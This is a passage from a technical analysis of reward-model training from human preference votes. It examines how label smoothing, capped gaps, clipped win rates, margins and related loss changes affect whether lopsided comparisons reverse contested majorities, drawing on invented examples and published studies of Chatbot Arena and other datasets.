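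Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, come closer to measuring contested pairs separately. They trained ten reward models on Anthropic's comparisons, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair. They call this average the preference strength. It was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, which means that the models on average gave the rejected response a higher reward, even though they had trained on the opposite label.

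As a check on the measure of preference strength, GPT-4 relabeled held-out pairs in groups of 500. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the pairs with the highest average strength, 54.4% of those with an average near zero, and 16.4% of those with the most negative average. New reward models were then trained on separate slices of the data.

| Slice of the training data | Ordinary labels | Smoothed labels |
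|---|---|---|
| Strongest 10% | Training loss falls quickly to zero while validation loss rises | Clear improvement |
| Ambiguous pairs, 30th to 40th percentile from the bottom | Accuracy near chance | Almost no effect |
| Weakest 10%, mostly wrong labels | Worse than chance | Less harm from the wrong labels |

The result on ambiguous pairs is consistent with the invariance argument. If the labels in a slice are close to coin flips, smoothing shrinks an already weak signal without changing the ranking. On the strongest pairs, an ordinary model can keep lowering the loss by widening the reward gaps, and Wang and colleagues believe it does so by learning superficial patterns. With 5% smoothing, the average loss cannot fall below 0.20, so there is less to gain from widening the gaps.

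This is still indirect evidence about lopsided and contested comparisons. Each pair had one human label, and models trained on those labels estimated the preference strength, so a pair could get a high estimate because it shared an obvious feature with many others. Training was also done separately on each slice, which can show whether contested pairs benefit from smoothing, but not whether smoothing stops lopsided pairs elsewhere in the data from reversing the model's preferences on contested pairs.

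In full training runs, Wang and colleagues smoothed only the labels with negative strength and added a loss term based on the strength of each preference. The reward models were more stable across three validation sets than those trained the ordinary way. The methods differed mostly on ambiguous and probably mislabelled validation pairs. The team reports that smoothing and reversing suspect labels made the models learn less from such pairs and do better on the rest. If some of those pairs reflected real disagreement between annotators, the lower accuracy on them might be a drawback. GPT-4 judged the final language models clearly less harmful than the baseline but only slightly more helpful. Because training also used the added loss term, it is hard to attribute either result to smoothing.

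### Different flip rates for different pairs

The invariance proofs assume one flip rate for all pairs, which more recent work questions. *RE-PO* objects to treating every label as equally reliable when annotators differ in skill and effort. *DPO-PRO* adds a penalty for overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, whereas smoothing penalizes every pair at the same rate per unit of reward gap. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate error probability for each pair with a logistic regression. Its inputs include the lengths of the two responses and the current reward gap between them. Training alternates between updating the error model and the language model.

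When the rates differ between pairs, the order can change even with one feature. In the length example, the 99% pair's 98 net votes outweigh nine contested pairs with 10 each. If a developer smooths only the contested pairs, at 20%, each has 6 net votes and the 99% pair outweighs 16 of them. If the developer instead applies the corrected loss to the contested pairs with a 20% error rate, each counts for 16.7 net votes and the 99% pair outweighs only five.

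People are probably more likely to make mistakes on close pairs, so both choices could seem reasonable, but they shift influence in opposite directions. Estimating the rates from the model's own margins is also risky. If the model has learned from lopsided comparisons to favour length, the majority's votes for the shorter answer on contested prompts will contradict its predictions. An error model that relies on the margin could treat those votes as mistakes, which would make the model's reversed preference on those prompts harder to correct.

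## Capped gaps and clipped win rates applied to the same examples

Label smoothing left most of the orders unchanged because it moves every win rate towards one half by the same proportion. A more selective method would limit only the lopsided comparisons. Researchers use terms like "clipping", "capping" and "truncation" for at least four such methods, which can give different results on the same votes.

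| Device | Rule |
|---|---|
| Capped gap | A vote's loss stops falling once the gap in its favour reaches $M$ |
| Clipped win rate | A win rate above $q$ enters the fit as $q$, and one below $1-q$ as $1-q$ |
| Bounded scores | Every score must stay within a fixed range |
| Fixed target gap | A vote's loss is lowest at a gap of $M$ and rises on either side |

A fifth use does not affect training. Sun and colleagues bound the error of a neural-network reward model with a "truncated" risk, which caps the log ratio of the true probability to the predicted one at $B$. Without that cap, one prediction close to zero could make the risk infinite.

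The next table gives the results for capped gaps and clipped win rates.

| Example | Capped gap | Clipped win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Length, nine contested pairs | Longer answer favoured at every $M$ | Shorter answer favoured for $q$ below 95% |
| 100 voters | $a$ first for $M$ above 0.62, tied with $b$ below | $b$ first for $q$ below 70% |
| Four-response chain | $b$ above $a$ for $M$ below 4.39 | $b$ above $a$ for $q$ below 98.8% |
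| Near-duplicate | $c$ above $c'$ at every $M$ | $c$ above $c'$ at every $q$ |

### Capping the gap

When the gap in favour of the voter's choice is $g$, a capped vote adds a loss of

$$\ln\big(1+e^{-\min(g,M)}\big) = \max\big\{\ln(1+e^{-g}),\ \ln(1+e^{-M})\big\}$$

This loss is still convex, because the maximum of a convex function and a constant is convex. Once the gap on a pair exceeds $M$, the votes for the leading response no longer contribute to the gradient, but the votes against it still push the gap down. A pair with a 99% win rate, fitted on its own, therefore settles at a gap of $M$ if $M$ is below 4.60.

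A cap has an effect only if the fitted gap would otherwise exceed it. In most of the examples, the fitted gap on the lopsided pair is already small, so a cap changes little. In the length example with nine contested pairs, the fitted gap on the 99% pair is 0.016. The slope of the capped loss at zero is still one half, so the net-vote rule applies and the weight keeps its sign at every $M$.

In the 100-voter profile, the widest fitted gap is the 1.59 between $a$ and $c$, so a cap above 1.59 changes nothing. A lower cap holds $a$ at $M$ above $c$, and the score of $b$ then satisfies

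$$\sigma(r_b-M)+\sigma(r_b)=1.15$$

The two responses tie when $\tfrac12+\sigma(M)=1.15$, which gives $\sigma(M)=0.65$ and $M=0.62$.

| Cap $M$ | Score of a | Score of b | Lead of a over b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.59 or more | 1.59 | 1.15 | 0.44 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.09 |
| 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

Under a lower cap, $b$ still can't pass $a$. If $b$ rose more than $M$ above $c$, the 60 votes for $b$ over $c$ would stop pulling it up, while the 40 votes for $c$ would pull it down with a combined pull of at least 0.20 per voter. The direct vote against $a$ pulls $b$ up by only 0.05. So the cap never gives the majority's order and can remove the reversal only by giving $a$ and $b$ the same score. At caps low enough to do that, the model predicts 65% or less on a pair where 99% of voters agree.

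The four-response chain is different because the model fits every gap exactly. A cap $M$ below 4.60 reduces the gap between $a$ and $c$ to $M$. The gap between $b$ and $c$ consists of two steps of 2.197, which a cap above 2.197 doesn't change, so $b$ moves ahead of $a$ when $M$ falls below 4.39. If $M$ is below 2.197, the gaps to $c$ are $M$ for $a$ and $2M$ for $b$, so $b$ stays ahead. At $M=2.2$ the model predicts that $b$ wins 90% of the votes against $a$. A cap of about 4.19 would reproduce the 55% that people would actually give $b$. As with smoothing, if 55% would choose $a$ instead, a cap below 4.39 creates a reversal.

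In the near-duplicate example, a cap above 0.51 has no effect because no fitted gap is wider than that. With the score of $c$ set to zero, the weights on helpfulness and harmlessness add up to $(2r_a-7r_b)/9$, so $c'$ scores above $c$ only if the score of $a$ is more than 3.5 times that of $b$. In the ordinary fit, it is 1.7 times that of $b$. A lower cap limits the score of $a$ first, which reduces the ratio further. The general result of Ge and colleagues also covers this loss, because the loss is convex and never decreases as the gap against a voter's preference widens.

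### Limiting the gap in both directions

A developer could also clamp the gap to between $-M$ and $M$ before computing the loss. This makes the loss flat at both ends, so it isn't convex. A vote against a response that leads by more than $M$ then contributes no gradient.

In the near-duplicate example, disagreement keeps the weights small because the ordinary loss can grow without limit, as Hollender and Kraiczy note. The clamped loss never exceeds $\ln(1+e^{M})$, so the weights can grow. At $M=0.4$, a weight of 40 on helpfulness alone gives every pair a gap of at least 0.4 in the majority's direction, so each pair reaches its lowest possible loss, and $c'$ scores above $c$. The best fit at $M=1$ also keeps $c'$ above $c$. But every gap in the ordinary fit lies between −1 and 1, so that fit is still a local minimum of the clamped loss, and training that starts from zero weights would probably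 stop there.

Clamping can also restore the majority's order among the 100 voters. The best fit puts $b$ first when $M$ is below about 0.93. Between 0.62 and 0.93 there is also a local minimum with $a$ first, so the result depends on where training starts. As $M$ approaches zero, the loss on a pair depends almost entirely on which response leads, and the best fit is the order that agrees with the most votes. Voting theorists call this way of choosing an order the Kemeny rule, and it satisfies pairwise majority consistency. Here, $b, a, c$ agrees with 214 of the 300 votes and $a, b, c$ with 204.

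In the chain, however, clamping leaves the order of $a$ and $b$ undetermined, because with $M=3$ any gap of 3 or more between $a$ and $c$ gives the same loss.

### Clipping the win rate

Clipping changes the votes before the fit, so it has an effect even where the model has underfitted the lopsided pair. In the length example, the lopsided 99% pair contributes $100(2q-1)$ net votes after clipping to $q$, while each contested pair still contributes 10. When $q$ is below 95%, the nine contested pairs outweigh the lopsided one, and the model orders them correctly but ranks the answer that breaks off above the complete one. At a $q$ of 75%, five contested pairs balance the lopsided one, compared with 9.8 before clipping.

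In the 100-voter profile, clipping win rates at $q$ lowers the Borda score of $a$ from 1.44 to $0.45+q$. The score of $b$ stays at 1.15 as long as $q$ is above 60%, so $b$ comes first when $q$ is below 70%. Clipping at 95% still leaves $a$ well ahead, with a score of 1.40. Clipping at 65% restores the majority's order, but the model then predicts that $a$ beats $c$ only about 62% of the time.

In a chain with no closed loops, clipping win rates at $q$ is the same as capping the gap at the log-odds of $q$, so the clipping threshold of 98.8% corresponds to the cap of 4.39. In the near-duplicate example, clipping, like smoothing, reduces the influence of the one comparison that everyone agrees on. It doesn't change the disputed 60% pairs unless $q$ is below 60%.

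With one vote per pair, clipping win rates at $q$ is exactly label smoothing with a flip rate of $1-q$. A developer needs many votes on each pair to clip a 99% preference while leaving a 55% preference unchanged.

### Bounds on the scores

Bounding the scores limits the gap between the best and worst responses instead of the gap on each compared pair. If all scores must lie within a range of width $W$, the 100-voter profile gives the same result as a cap of $W$, with a tie when $W$ is 0.62 or less. In the chain, $b$ does not move ahead of $a$. When $W$ is below 4.39, the fit ties them at the top of the range.

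Wang and colleagues explain why a tight bound also biases scores that the data could support. If two responses have true scores of 1 and −1 and the fit confines scores to that range, some samples of votes put the first response's estimate below 1 and none can put it above, so the estimate is too low on average. Without a bound, the estimate tends to be too high. Log-odds curve upward above a win rate of one half, so extra wins raise the score more than the same number of extra losses lower it. Some samples give an infinite score, so the average is undefined.

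With five votes between these two responses, the average estimate of the first score is 0.80 when the limit is 1 and 1.33 when the limit is 2. A limit of about 1.39 would remove the bias. Widening a bound can therefore overshoot when votes are few, but the overshoot disappears as votes accumulate. When all $d$ items meet $k$ times each, Wang and colleagues prove that the worst bias is at least of order $1/\sqrt{dk}$ under the tight bound and at most of order $(\ln d+\ln k)/(dk)$ under any fixed wider bound. The mean squared error is of order $1/k$ under either bound, which is the best possible rate. In their simulations, the best bound was always wider than the true range but approached it as $k$ grew. Since developers rarely know the true range, Wang and colleagues advise estimating it generously.

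All of this assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true and that the true scores lie within the narrower range. If no set of scores fits the votes, there are no true scores against which to judge a bound. In a linear reward model, limiting the length of the weight vector can also reverse a preference by itself, as Hollender and Kraiczy's one-voter example showed.

### A fixed target gap

A squared loss such as $(M-g)^2$ gives every vote the same target. If a share $p$ of voters choose the first response, the average loss is

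$$p\,(M-g)^2+(1-p)\,(M+g)^2$$

which is lowest at $g=M(2p-1)$. A 99% pair then needs a gap of $0.98M$ and a 55% pair a gap of $0.10M$. The ratio between the gaps is 9.8, the same as the ratio between the two pairs' pulls at zero gap under the Bradley–Terry loss.

The target changes the scale of the scores but not their order. In the length example, the weight has the same sign as before. Among the 100 voters, $a$ leads $b$ by $0.19M$, and in the chain, $b$ leads $a$ by $0.62M$. The near-duplicate is still reversed.

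With one label per pair and a flexible model, a fixed target also pulls back gaps that have grown wider than $M$. In *ξ-DPO*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters. They trained a language model directly on comparisons, as DPO does, and measured a gap as the difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token, divided by the absolute value of their sum. The loss is the squared distance between this gap and a target. Once the gap passes the target, the loss becomes almost flat in the main version and either becomes exactly flat or rises again in the comparison versions.

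Llama 3 8B Instruct was trained on one dataset with each version. On AlpacaEval 2, a judging model compares the trained model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The score below is the win rate, corrected for length.

| Loss beyond the target | AlpacaEval 2 score |
|---|---|
| Almost flat | 57.5% |
| Exactly flat | 57.2% |
| Rises again | 21.7% |
| Model before this training | 24.0% |

Pulling wide gaps back left the model slightly worse than it started. Fan and colleagues explain that the training lowered the reward of preferred responses and raised that of rejected ones. The result may depend on their target, which was the 95th percentile of the gaps before training. IPO, an older method that also uses a squared loss with a fixed target, scored 40.6% on the same model and data, above the starting model but below ordinary DPO at 51.9%. The experiment suggests that a cap is safer than a fixed target,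 but Fan and colleagues didn't measure how either affects contested comparisons. They also used a reward model, rather than people, to select the preferred responses.

### Extra margins for strong preferences

Some developers have done the reverse of capping and asked for a wider gap when a preference is strong. In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta describes a reward model trained on comparisons for which annotators also recorded, on a four-point scale, how much better the preferred response was. The loss for each vote was

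$$-\ln\sigma(g-m)$$

where the margin $m$ was larger for stronger preferences. In the larger of two versions it was 3 for "significantly better", 2 for "better", 1 for "slightly better" and 0 for "negligibly better / unsure". The smaller version divided these margins by three.

A margin of 3 raises a vote's pull at zero gap from 0.50 to 0.95 times the feature difference. Suppose that in the length example the 99 voters who prefer the complete answer call it significantly better, so their votes get this margin and the other votes have none. The lopsided pair then outweighs 18 contested pairs instead of nine. Fitted alone, it would have a gap of 7.6 instead of 4.6. If the 99 votes for $a$ over $c$ in the 100-voter profile get the same margin, $a$'s lead over $b$ grows from 0.44 to 1.22.

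Meta measured the accuracy of its helpfulness reward model separately for each rating.

| Rating of the test pair | No margin | Small margin | Large margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 79.1% | 80.4% | 80.7% |
| Better | 66.9% | 67.3% | 67.5% |
| Slightly better | 59.8% | 60.4% | 60.5% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.5% | 55.0% | 54.3% |
| Average | 62.5% | 63.0% | 62.9% |

The larger margin improved accuracy on clear pairs but lost the small margin's gain on the closest ones. This is consistent with the examples, but accuracy on the closest pairs was only 0.2 percentage points lower than with no margin and 0.7 lower than with the small margin, which may be noise. One annotator's rating also doesn't measure a win rate, since voters could split evenly on a pair even if each of them felt strongly about it.

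The margins also spread the scores towards two extremes, and Meta warned that reinforcement learning can be sensitive to such a change. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, because any increasing transformation of the true reward leaves the best response unchanged. By that argument, the spread by itself would do no harm, but the argument concerns only which response is best, and the training algorithm also uses the sizes of the rewards.

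Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) attributes this to "diminishing improvements after data scaling". Meta also filtered out pairs of similar responses before training, which probably removed many contested comparisons. Nathan Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) that using preference strength has improved training in some cases but has not become standard practice.

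DPO has a built-in margin that is set by the starting model, not by the votes. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) points out that this margin is negative when the starting model favours the rejected response, so a model can reach a low loss while still preferring that response. For example, if the starting model gives the rejected response a log-probability 5 higher and training cuts the difference to 2, DPO computes a gap of 3 in favour of the chosen response and a loss of only 0.05 (with its scale parameter at 1). The trained model could therefore still prefer a response that every voter rejected.

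### Margins that vary from pair to pair

More recent methods adjust the loss for each pair. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) compares pairs of preferences by strength and uses the model's gap on the weaker one as the margin for the stronger. *Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) trains an ordinary reward model, then weights each comparison according to the gap that model predicts. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes Ada-Pref, a method by Hong and colleagues that learns a scaling factor for each pair, smaller for ambiguous preferences and larger for clear ones.

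Smaller factors let the model keep narrow gaps on contested pairs, but they also reduce those pairs' influence when other comparisons pull the other way. Halving the factor on the contested pairs in the length example would halve their pull at zero gap, so the 99% pair would outweigh 19 of them. Methods that estimate strength with another reward model can reinforce that model's errors. If that model favours length, its predicted gaps will be wide on pairs where the longer answer won, regardless of what share of people agreed.

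Few measurements exist for close pairs, and the most direct ones come from Fan and colleagues. They fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with a fixed margin on two kinds of data, one with small gaps between the preferred and rejected responses and one with large gaps. GPT-4 judged the results.

| Data | Margin of 6 | Margin of 3 | Margin of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gaps | 3.2% | 46.9% | 49.5% |
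| Large gaps | 31.5% | 30.7% | 30.2% |

A large margin ruined training on the small-gap data and helped slightly on the large-gap data. However, the two rows also used different multipliers on the gap, 2 for the small-gap data and 10 for the large-gap data. A margin of 6 therefore requires a difference in average log-probability of 3 in the first row and only 0.6 in the second. The different multipliers may explain much of the contrast.

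The multiplier works like a soft cap. When the preferred response already leads by 0.5, the gradient is 0.07 with a multiplier of 10, compared with 0.38 with a multiplier of 5. A larger multiplier also raises the gradient on pairs in the wrong order. Fan and colleagues cite results from an earlier method, β-DPO, in which raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the win rate on small-gap data from 43% to 33% and raised it on large-gap data from 7% to 31%. A multiplier that suits lopsided pairs could therefore work poorly for contested ones.

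Other evidence suggests that changing the loss helps only a little. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) compared the Bradley–Terry loss with alternatives, including focal loss, which gives less weight to comparisons the model already predicts well. Some alternatives did slightly better on difficult chat, safety and reasoning comparisons but worse on ordinary chat, and the plain Bradley–Terry loss had the best balance overall. The paper groups comparisons by subject and difficulty, not by how many people agreed, so its results don't show whether a softer loss stops lopsided comparisons from reversing contested ones.

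## What vote data show about lopsided comparisons

The examples so far use invented votes. Real votes can produce the same reversals only if they include both near-unanimous and closely divided comparisons, and if the reward model cannot fit all of them. Few public datasets can be used to check this, because most record only one vote per pair. According to *Whose Gold?* (2026), datasets that keep each annotator's label are scarce.

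### How often people agree about a pair

One exception is MultiPref, which has 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two experts rated each comparison on a five-point scale. According to *Whose Gold?*, the two crowdworkers agreed with each other, and so did the two experts, on 2,885 comparisons (27.6%), though the two groups sometimes disagreed.

The 27.6% figure is weak evidence about how many of the pairs are lopsided. If ties were impossible and everyone chose at random, both groups would still agree internally on a quarter of the comparisons. Ties make chance agreement rarer, so some of the observed agreement probably reflects real consensus.

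Small panels cannot measure win rates near one. The next table shows how panels of five would vote on pairs with different true win rates.

| True win rate | All five agree | Panel's majority matches the true majority |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 7% | 59% |
| 80% | 33% | 94% |
| 90% | 59% | 99% |
| 99% | 95% | over 99.9% |

A panel can be unanimous even when a fifth of all people would disagree with it. When 55% of people prefer one response, the panel's majority favors the other response 41% of the time.

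*Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorted 100 disputed comparisons from each of two datasets by the cause of the disagreement. Annotators differed over personal taste, how an answer should be organised, how long it should be, and whether and how a model should refuse a request. Earlier work had found that RLHF annotations favour longer answers in aggregate, but individuals often disagree about length. Both findings match the length example, which assumed an overall tendency in the votes and many contested comparisons.

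### Reversals in the Machine Deliberation rankings

The most direct count of reversals comes from the Machine Deliberation data, which Google DeepMind collected. Groups of five people each ranked four statements that a language model had written on a topic for debate. Nasipuri and colleagues fitted a linear Bradley–Terry model to these rankings and compared it with a method of their own, which gives each response $c$ a private correction called slack:

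$$r(c) = \theta\cdot x_c + \varepsilon_c$$

With unlimited slack, the model could produce any order without using the features. The method therefore finds the weights and corrections with the smallest total slack, $\sum_c|\varepsilon_c|$, under which the winner of every pair with a majority, unanimous or not, leads by at least a small margin. Where majorities form a cycle, the method first drops enough of them to break it, but never a unanimous one. It also keeps each weight between −1 and 1, because otherwise very large weights could meet the margins with almost no slack. This is a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently.

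Slack exists only for responses in the data, so a developer would have to score new responses with the weights alone. The weights that need the least slack can be poor. In one of the paper's examples, four responses have a single feature with values −3, −2, −1 and 60, and one voter ranks the third response first, then the second, the fourth and the first. A slightly negative weight needs the least total slack, 3.03, but contradicts the voter on four of the six pairs. A slightly positive weight needs slack of 4.95 and contradicts the voter on only two.

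The final version of the method therefore adds a second penalty. It sums how far the weights alone fall short of the margin for each pair, then multiplies the total by a constant $\lambda$. A larger $\lambda$ generally means fewer reversals and more slack.

Nasipuri and colleagues sampled 500 topics with 2,000 statements and represented each statement by an embedding of 768 numbers. They then counted how many pairs each method's weights put in the wrong order, without using the slack.

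| Pairs | Linear Bradley–Terry | Slack method |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous | 2.24% | 0.44% |
| Other majorities | 22.71% | 1.72% |
| All | 17.51% | 1.39% |

The paper's introduction reports a 16.12% reduction in violations. That figure is the difference in percentage points between the two rates in the last row; the number of reversals itself fell by about 92%. The total rate is an average of the two rows above it, weighted by the number of pairs in each, so about a quarter of the pairs must have been unanimous. The Bradley–Terry fit reversed disputed pairs ten times as often as unanimous ones.

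That alone doesn't show that unanimous pairs caused the reversals, since any error in the scores is more likely to reverse a pair with a narrow gap. The team also repeated the comparison with the embeddings compressed to between 25 and 500 features, and these runs are more informative. Four of the eight are below.

| Statements | Features | Unanimous pairs reversed: Bradley–Terry / slack | Other majorities reversed: Bradley–Terry / slack |
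|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 25 | 14.9% / 13.7% | 36.5% / 32.5% |
| 400 | 100 | 5.7% / 5.9% | 29.0% / 17.3% |
| 2,000 | 150 | 8.3% / 9.3% | 31.4% / 28.2% |
| 2,000 | 500 | 3.3% / 5.1% | 26.4% / 16.1% |

The Bradley–Terry fit reversed more of the disputed pairs than the slack method in all eight runs, but fewer of the unanimous pairs in five of them. The net-vote rule predicts this. A 5–0 vote has five net votes and a 3–2 vote has one, so when the features cannot fit both pairs, the likelihood gives more weight to the unanimous one. The slack method treats both kinds of pair alike once it has broken any cycles.

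Because the slack method treats all pairs equally, two contested pairs in the length example would be enough to make it score the broken-off answer above the complete one, even though 99% of voters preferred the complete one. Maximizing the likelihood would produce this result only with ten contested pairs.

There are several reasons to be careful with these percentages. The reversals are counted on the same rankings that both methods were fitted to, and the paper describes no test on new statements. The Bradley–Terry fit was limited to 100 iterations and to weights between −1 and 1, and these limits may have caused some of its reversals. The slack method has an advantage because its objective penalises the same errors that are being counted. A reversed 3–2 majority also may not be a mistake, since five people often misidentify a narrow majority.

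The comparison also lacks a tabular baseline. A tabular Bradley–Terry model fit to the same rankings would order each topic's four statements by Borda score, which would also reverse some majorities. Comparing that fit with the linear one would show how many reversals come from having too few features.

### Near-copies on Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, each language model has its own score, so shared features can't cause any misfit. Xing had already found that no set of scores matches the Arena win rates exactly. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, found one of the places where they fail to match, in votes between closely related models. They used 1.8 million votes on 129 models and added a multiplier $k$ to the Bradley–Terry formula:

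$$\ln\frac{P(i\text{ over }j)}{P(j\text{ over }i)} = k_{ij}\,(r_i-r_j)$$

The multiplier is 1 for unrelated models. A value above 1 means that voters favor the higher-scored model more often than the score gap implies. The researchers dropped ties and estimated the multiplier for three kinds of related model pairs.

| Relation | Multiplier | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
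| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

With a multiplier of 1.37, a predicted win rate of 55% becomes 57%, and 70% becomes 76%. For example, Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents imply 60.3%. A smaller set of votes from 2025 gave multipliers of 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17, though each interval reached or nearly reached 1.

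Bakshi and colleagues also checked the result without fitting any scores. For each pair of models, they compared the log-odds from direct votes with the log-odds implied by the two models' results against shared opponents. On average, the direct log-odds were 0.99 times the implied ones for unrelated models and 1.28 times for versions of one model. This supports the chain argument for unrelated models, since their log-odds add up almost exactly on average. There can still be errors on particular pairs, like the reversed one in the four-response chain.

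A likely reason is that two near-copies share most of their strengths and weaknesses, so voters compare them on the few details that differ. This supports the assumption behind the near-duplicate example, in which a small change in features produces a clear preference. Xing's attention model implies the opposite, that votes are less decisive when differences are hard to notice. Near-copies on Arena also tie more often, in 44% of votes between versions of one model compared with 35% between unrelated models.

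The excess decisiveness also affects the scores of other models. Suppose A′ is an older version of model A, model B beats A in 51% of votes, and all three pairs have equally many votes. If A scores 0.50 above A′, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats A′ 62.2% of the time and B beats A′ 63.2% of the time. B then has the higher Borda score and ranks first. If the excess decisiveness multiplies the gap between A and A′ by 1.37, A beats A′ 66.5% of the time. B's win rate against A′ is unchanged, so A now ranks first.

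| Model | Borda score, multiplier 1 | Borda score, multiplier 1.37 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.490 + 0.622 = 1.112 | 0.490 + 0.665 = 1.155 |
| B | 0.510 + 0.632 = 1.142 | 0.510 + 0.632 = 1.142 |

A now comes first, although most voters prefer B. This happens for the same reason as in the 100-voter profile, but here the vote on the other pair is far from unanimous and can reverse only a very narrow majority.

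On the real leaderboard, about 89% of the votes are between unrelated models, so votes between relatives have little effect on the scores. When Bakshi and colleagues corrected for relatedness, the largest change in any score was 8 Elo points (0.05 in log-odds). No model moved more than three places, and no two siblings swapped places. Ignoring relatedness mainly distorts the predicted odds between relatives, which on held-out votes were about 9% too close to even on the log-odds scale. In their simulations, about 260 direct votes were enough to estimate the win rate between two siblings to within 3 percentage points. Estimates from votes against other opponents were off by about 2.5 percentage points, however many votes there were.

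None of this tests the effect of near-unanimous votes. The score gaps between related models average about half a unit, or a win rate of 62%. Most of these pairs are therefore contested by the standard of the earlier examples. A higher multiplier makes such a pair somewhat less contested.

Reward models may have a similar problem, because training pairs often consist of two answers from the same language model. Bakshi and colleagues looked for this problem in 177,467 human comparisons of summaries. Pairs from the same model had a multiplier of 1.17 overall, but only 1.02 in the subset that the dataset's creators used to train reward models. The multiplier also fell as the summaries became more alike in meaning, the opposite of the pattern on Arena. Bakshi and colleagues call the result inconclusive.

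### How much one vote can change a ranking

A flipped vote changes the log-likelihood, the measure Brocai and Becker used, much more on a lopsided pair than on a contested one. But it changes the residual by exactly one whatever the reward gap, so it shifts the gradient by the same amount on a 99% pair as on a 55% pair with the same feature difference.

Errors on far-apart pairs can still damage a ranking more, because they nearly always favor the weaker text. Errors on close pairs go both ways and partly cancel. In the same paper's test on school reading passages, for example, GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano kept their verdicts about equally often when the two passages swapped places, in 80% and 78% of cases.

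| Judge | Verdict kept, closest quarter of pairs | Verdict kept, farthest quarter | Correlation with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 66% | 96% | 0.83 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 72% | 90% | 0.69 |

The model that was steadier on distant pairs ranked the passages better. But this test depends on language models' judgments, and consistency is only a rough stand-in for accuracy. According to the paper, no known study has systematically examined how well annotator disagreement tracks the gap between two texts.

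Removing a vote is different from flipping it, and here lopsided pairs do stand out. If $y$ is 1 when the first model won and 0 otherwise, $q$ is the predicted win rate and $d$ is the feature difference, removing the vote changes the scores by about

$$-H^{-1}(y-q)\,d$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the total loss. Suppose the stronger model has a predicted win rate of 95%. One of its expected wins has a residual of 0.05, while an upset has a residual of −0.95. Removing the upset therefore changes the scores 19 times as much as removing an expected win.

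Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two votes from Chatbot Arena data, 0.003% of the total, moved GPT-4-0125-preview into first place ahead of GPT-4-1106-preview. In those votes, GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to two much smaller models, Vicuna-13b and Stripedhyena-nous-7b, so the order of the top two models depended on two comparisons with weaker ones.

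In *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026) extended the idea to seven datasets and to flipped and added votes. They estimated each vote's influence with the formula above, applied the most influential changes and refitted the model to confirm the result. The table gives the number of changes that replaced the top-ranked model or team. Fewer changes might also be enough, because the method doesn't refit the model while choosing votes.

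| Data | Comparisons | Dropped | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena subset | 57,477 | 5 | 3 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,849 | 50 | 25 |
| MT-Bench (expert-written questions) | 3,355 | 92 | 46 |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 24 | 15 |

On Vision Arena and MT-Bench, changing the winner took exactly twice as many dropped votes as flipped votes. This ratio would be expected if the influential votes came from close pairs, where dropping a vote removes a residual of about one half and flipping it changes the residual by one. If the influential votes were upsets in lopsided pairs, the two counts would be nearly equal. The ratio for the Arena subset falls between these cases. This evidence is only suggestive, because the best votes to drop and the best votes to flip may come from different pairs, and the counts aren't split by win rate.

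The numbers are small partly because the leading models are so close. Random changes hardly moved the rankings. Oyarhoseini and colleagues also applied a stricter test at a chosen rank on each leaderboard. It required the lower model to overtake the one above it by more than their confidence intervals, which took 13 times as many changes on average. At rank 22 on the Arena subset, it took 19 dropped votes instead of two. A leaderboard that reports which models are statistically tied would therefore be much less sensitive to a few votes.

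Removing an entire model can be more disruptive. In the Arena subset, removing the most influential model, which accounted for 6.2% of the votes, changed the ranks of 28 other models by up to ten places. In the 100-voter profile, too, the order of $a$ and $b$ depended on whether $c$ was in the pool. On MT-Bench, however, removing the most influential model along with 30.3% of the votes changed no ranks.

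These studies show that votes involving other models can decide the order of two nearly tied models. They don't compare that order with a reliable measure of which of the two most people would vote for, so they can't show whether a fit that includes the influential votes matches or reverses the majority preference.

### An experiment that would isolate the effect

None of these studies isolates the causal effect of lopsided comparisons on how a model ranks contested pairs. That would require an experiment that changes the lopsided comparisons, keeps the contested ones fixed, and then checks how the model ranks the responses in contested pairs not used in training.

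Length would be a convenient feature to manipulate. The experimenters would first need contested pairs with reliable majorities. With 400 votes on a pair, the standard error of the win rate is 2.5 percentage points, so a measured win rate of 55% is two standard errors from a tie. They would train on some of these pairs and test on the rest.

The experimenters would then train the same reward model on three datasets:

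| Training data | Contested comparisons | Lopsided comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same in all three | None |
| Longer answers win | Same in all three | The preferred answer is longer |
| Shorter answers win | Same in all three | The preferred answer is shorter |

The last two datasets would have equal numbers of lopsided comparisons, matched for subject, win rate and difference in length. If lopsided votes influence contested pairs through length, the model trained on the first of these datasets should reverse more of the test pairs on which most people prefer the shorter answer, and the model trained on the second should reverse more of those on which most people prefer the longer one. Several training runs with different random seeds would show how much of the difference is noise.

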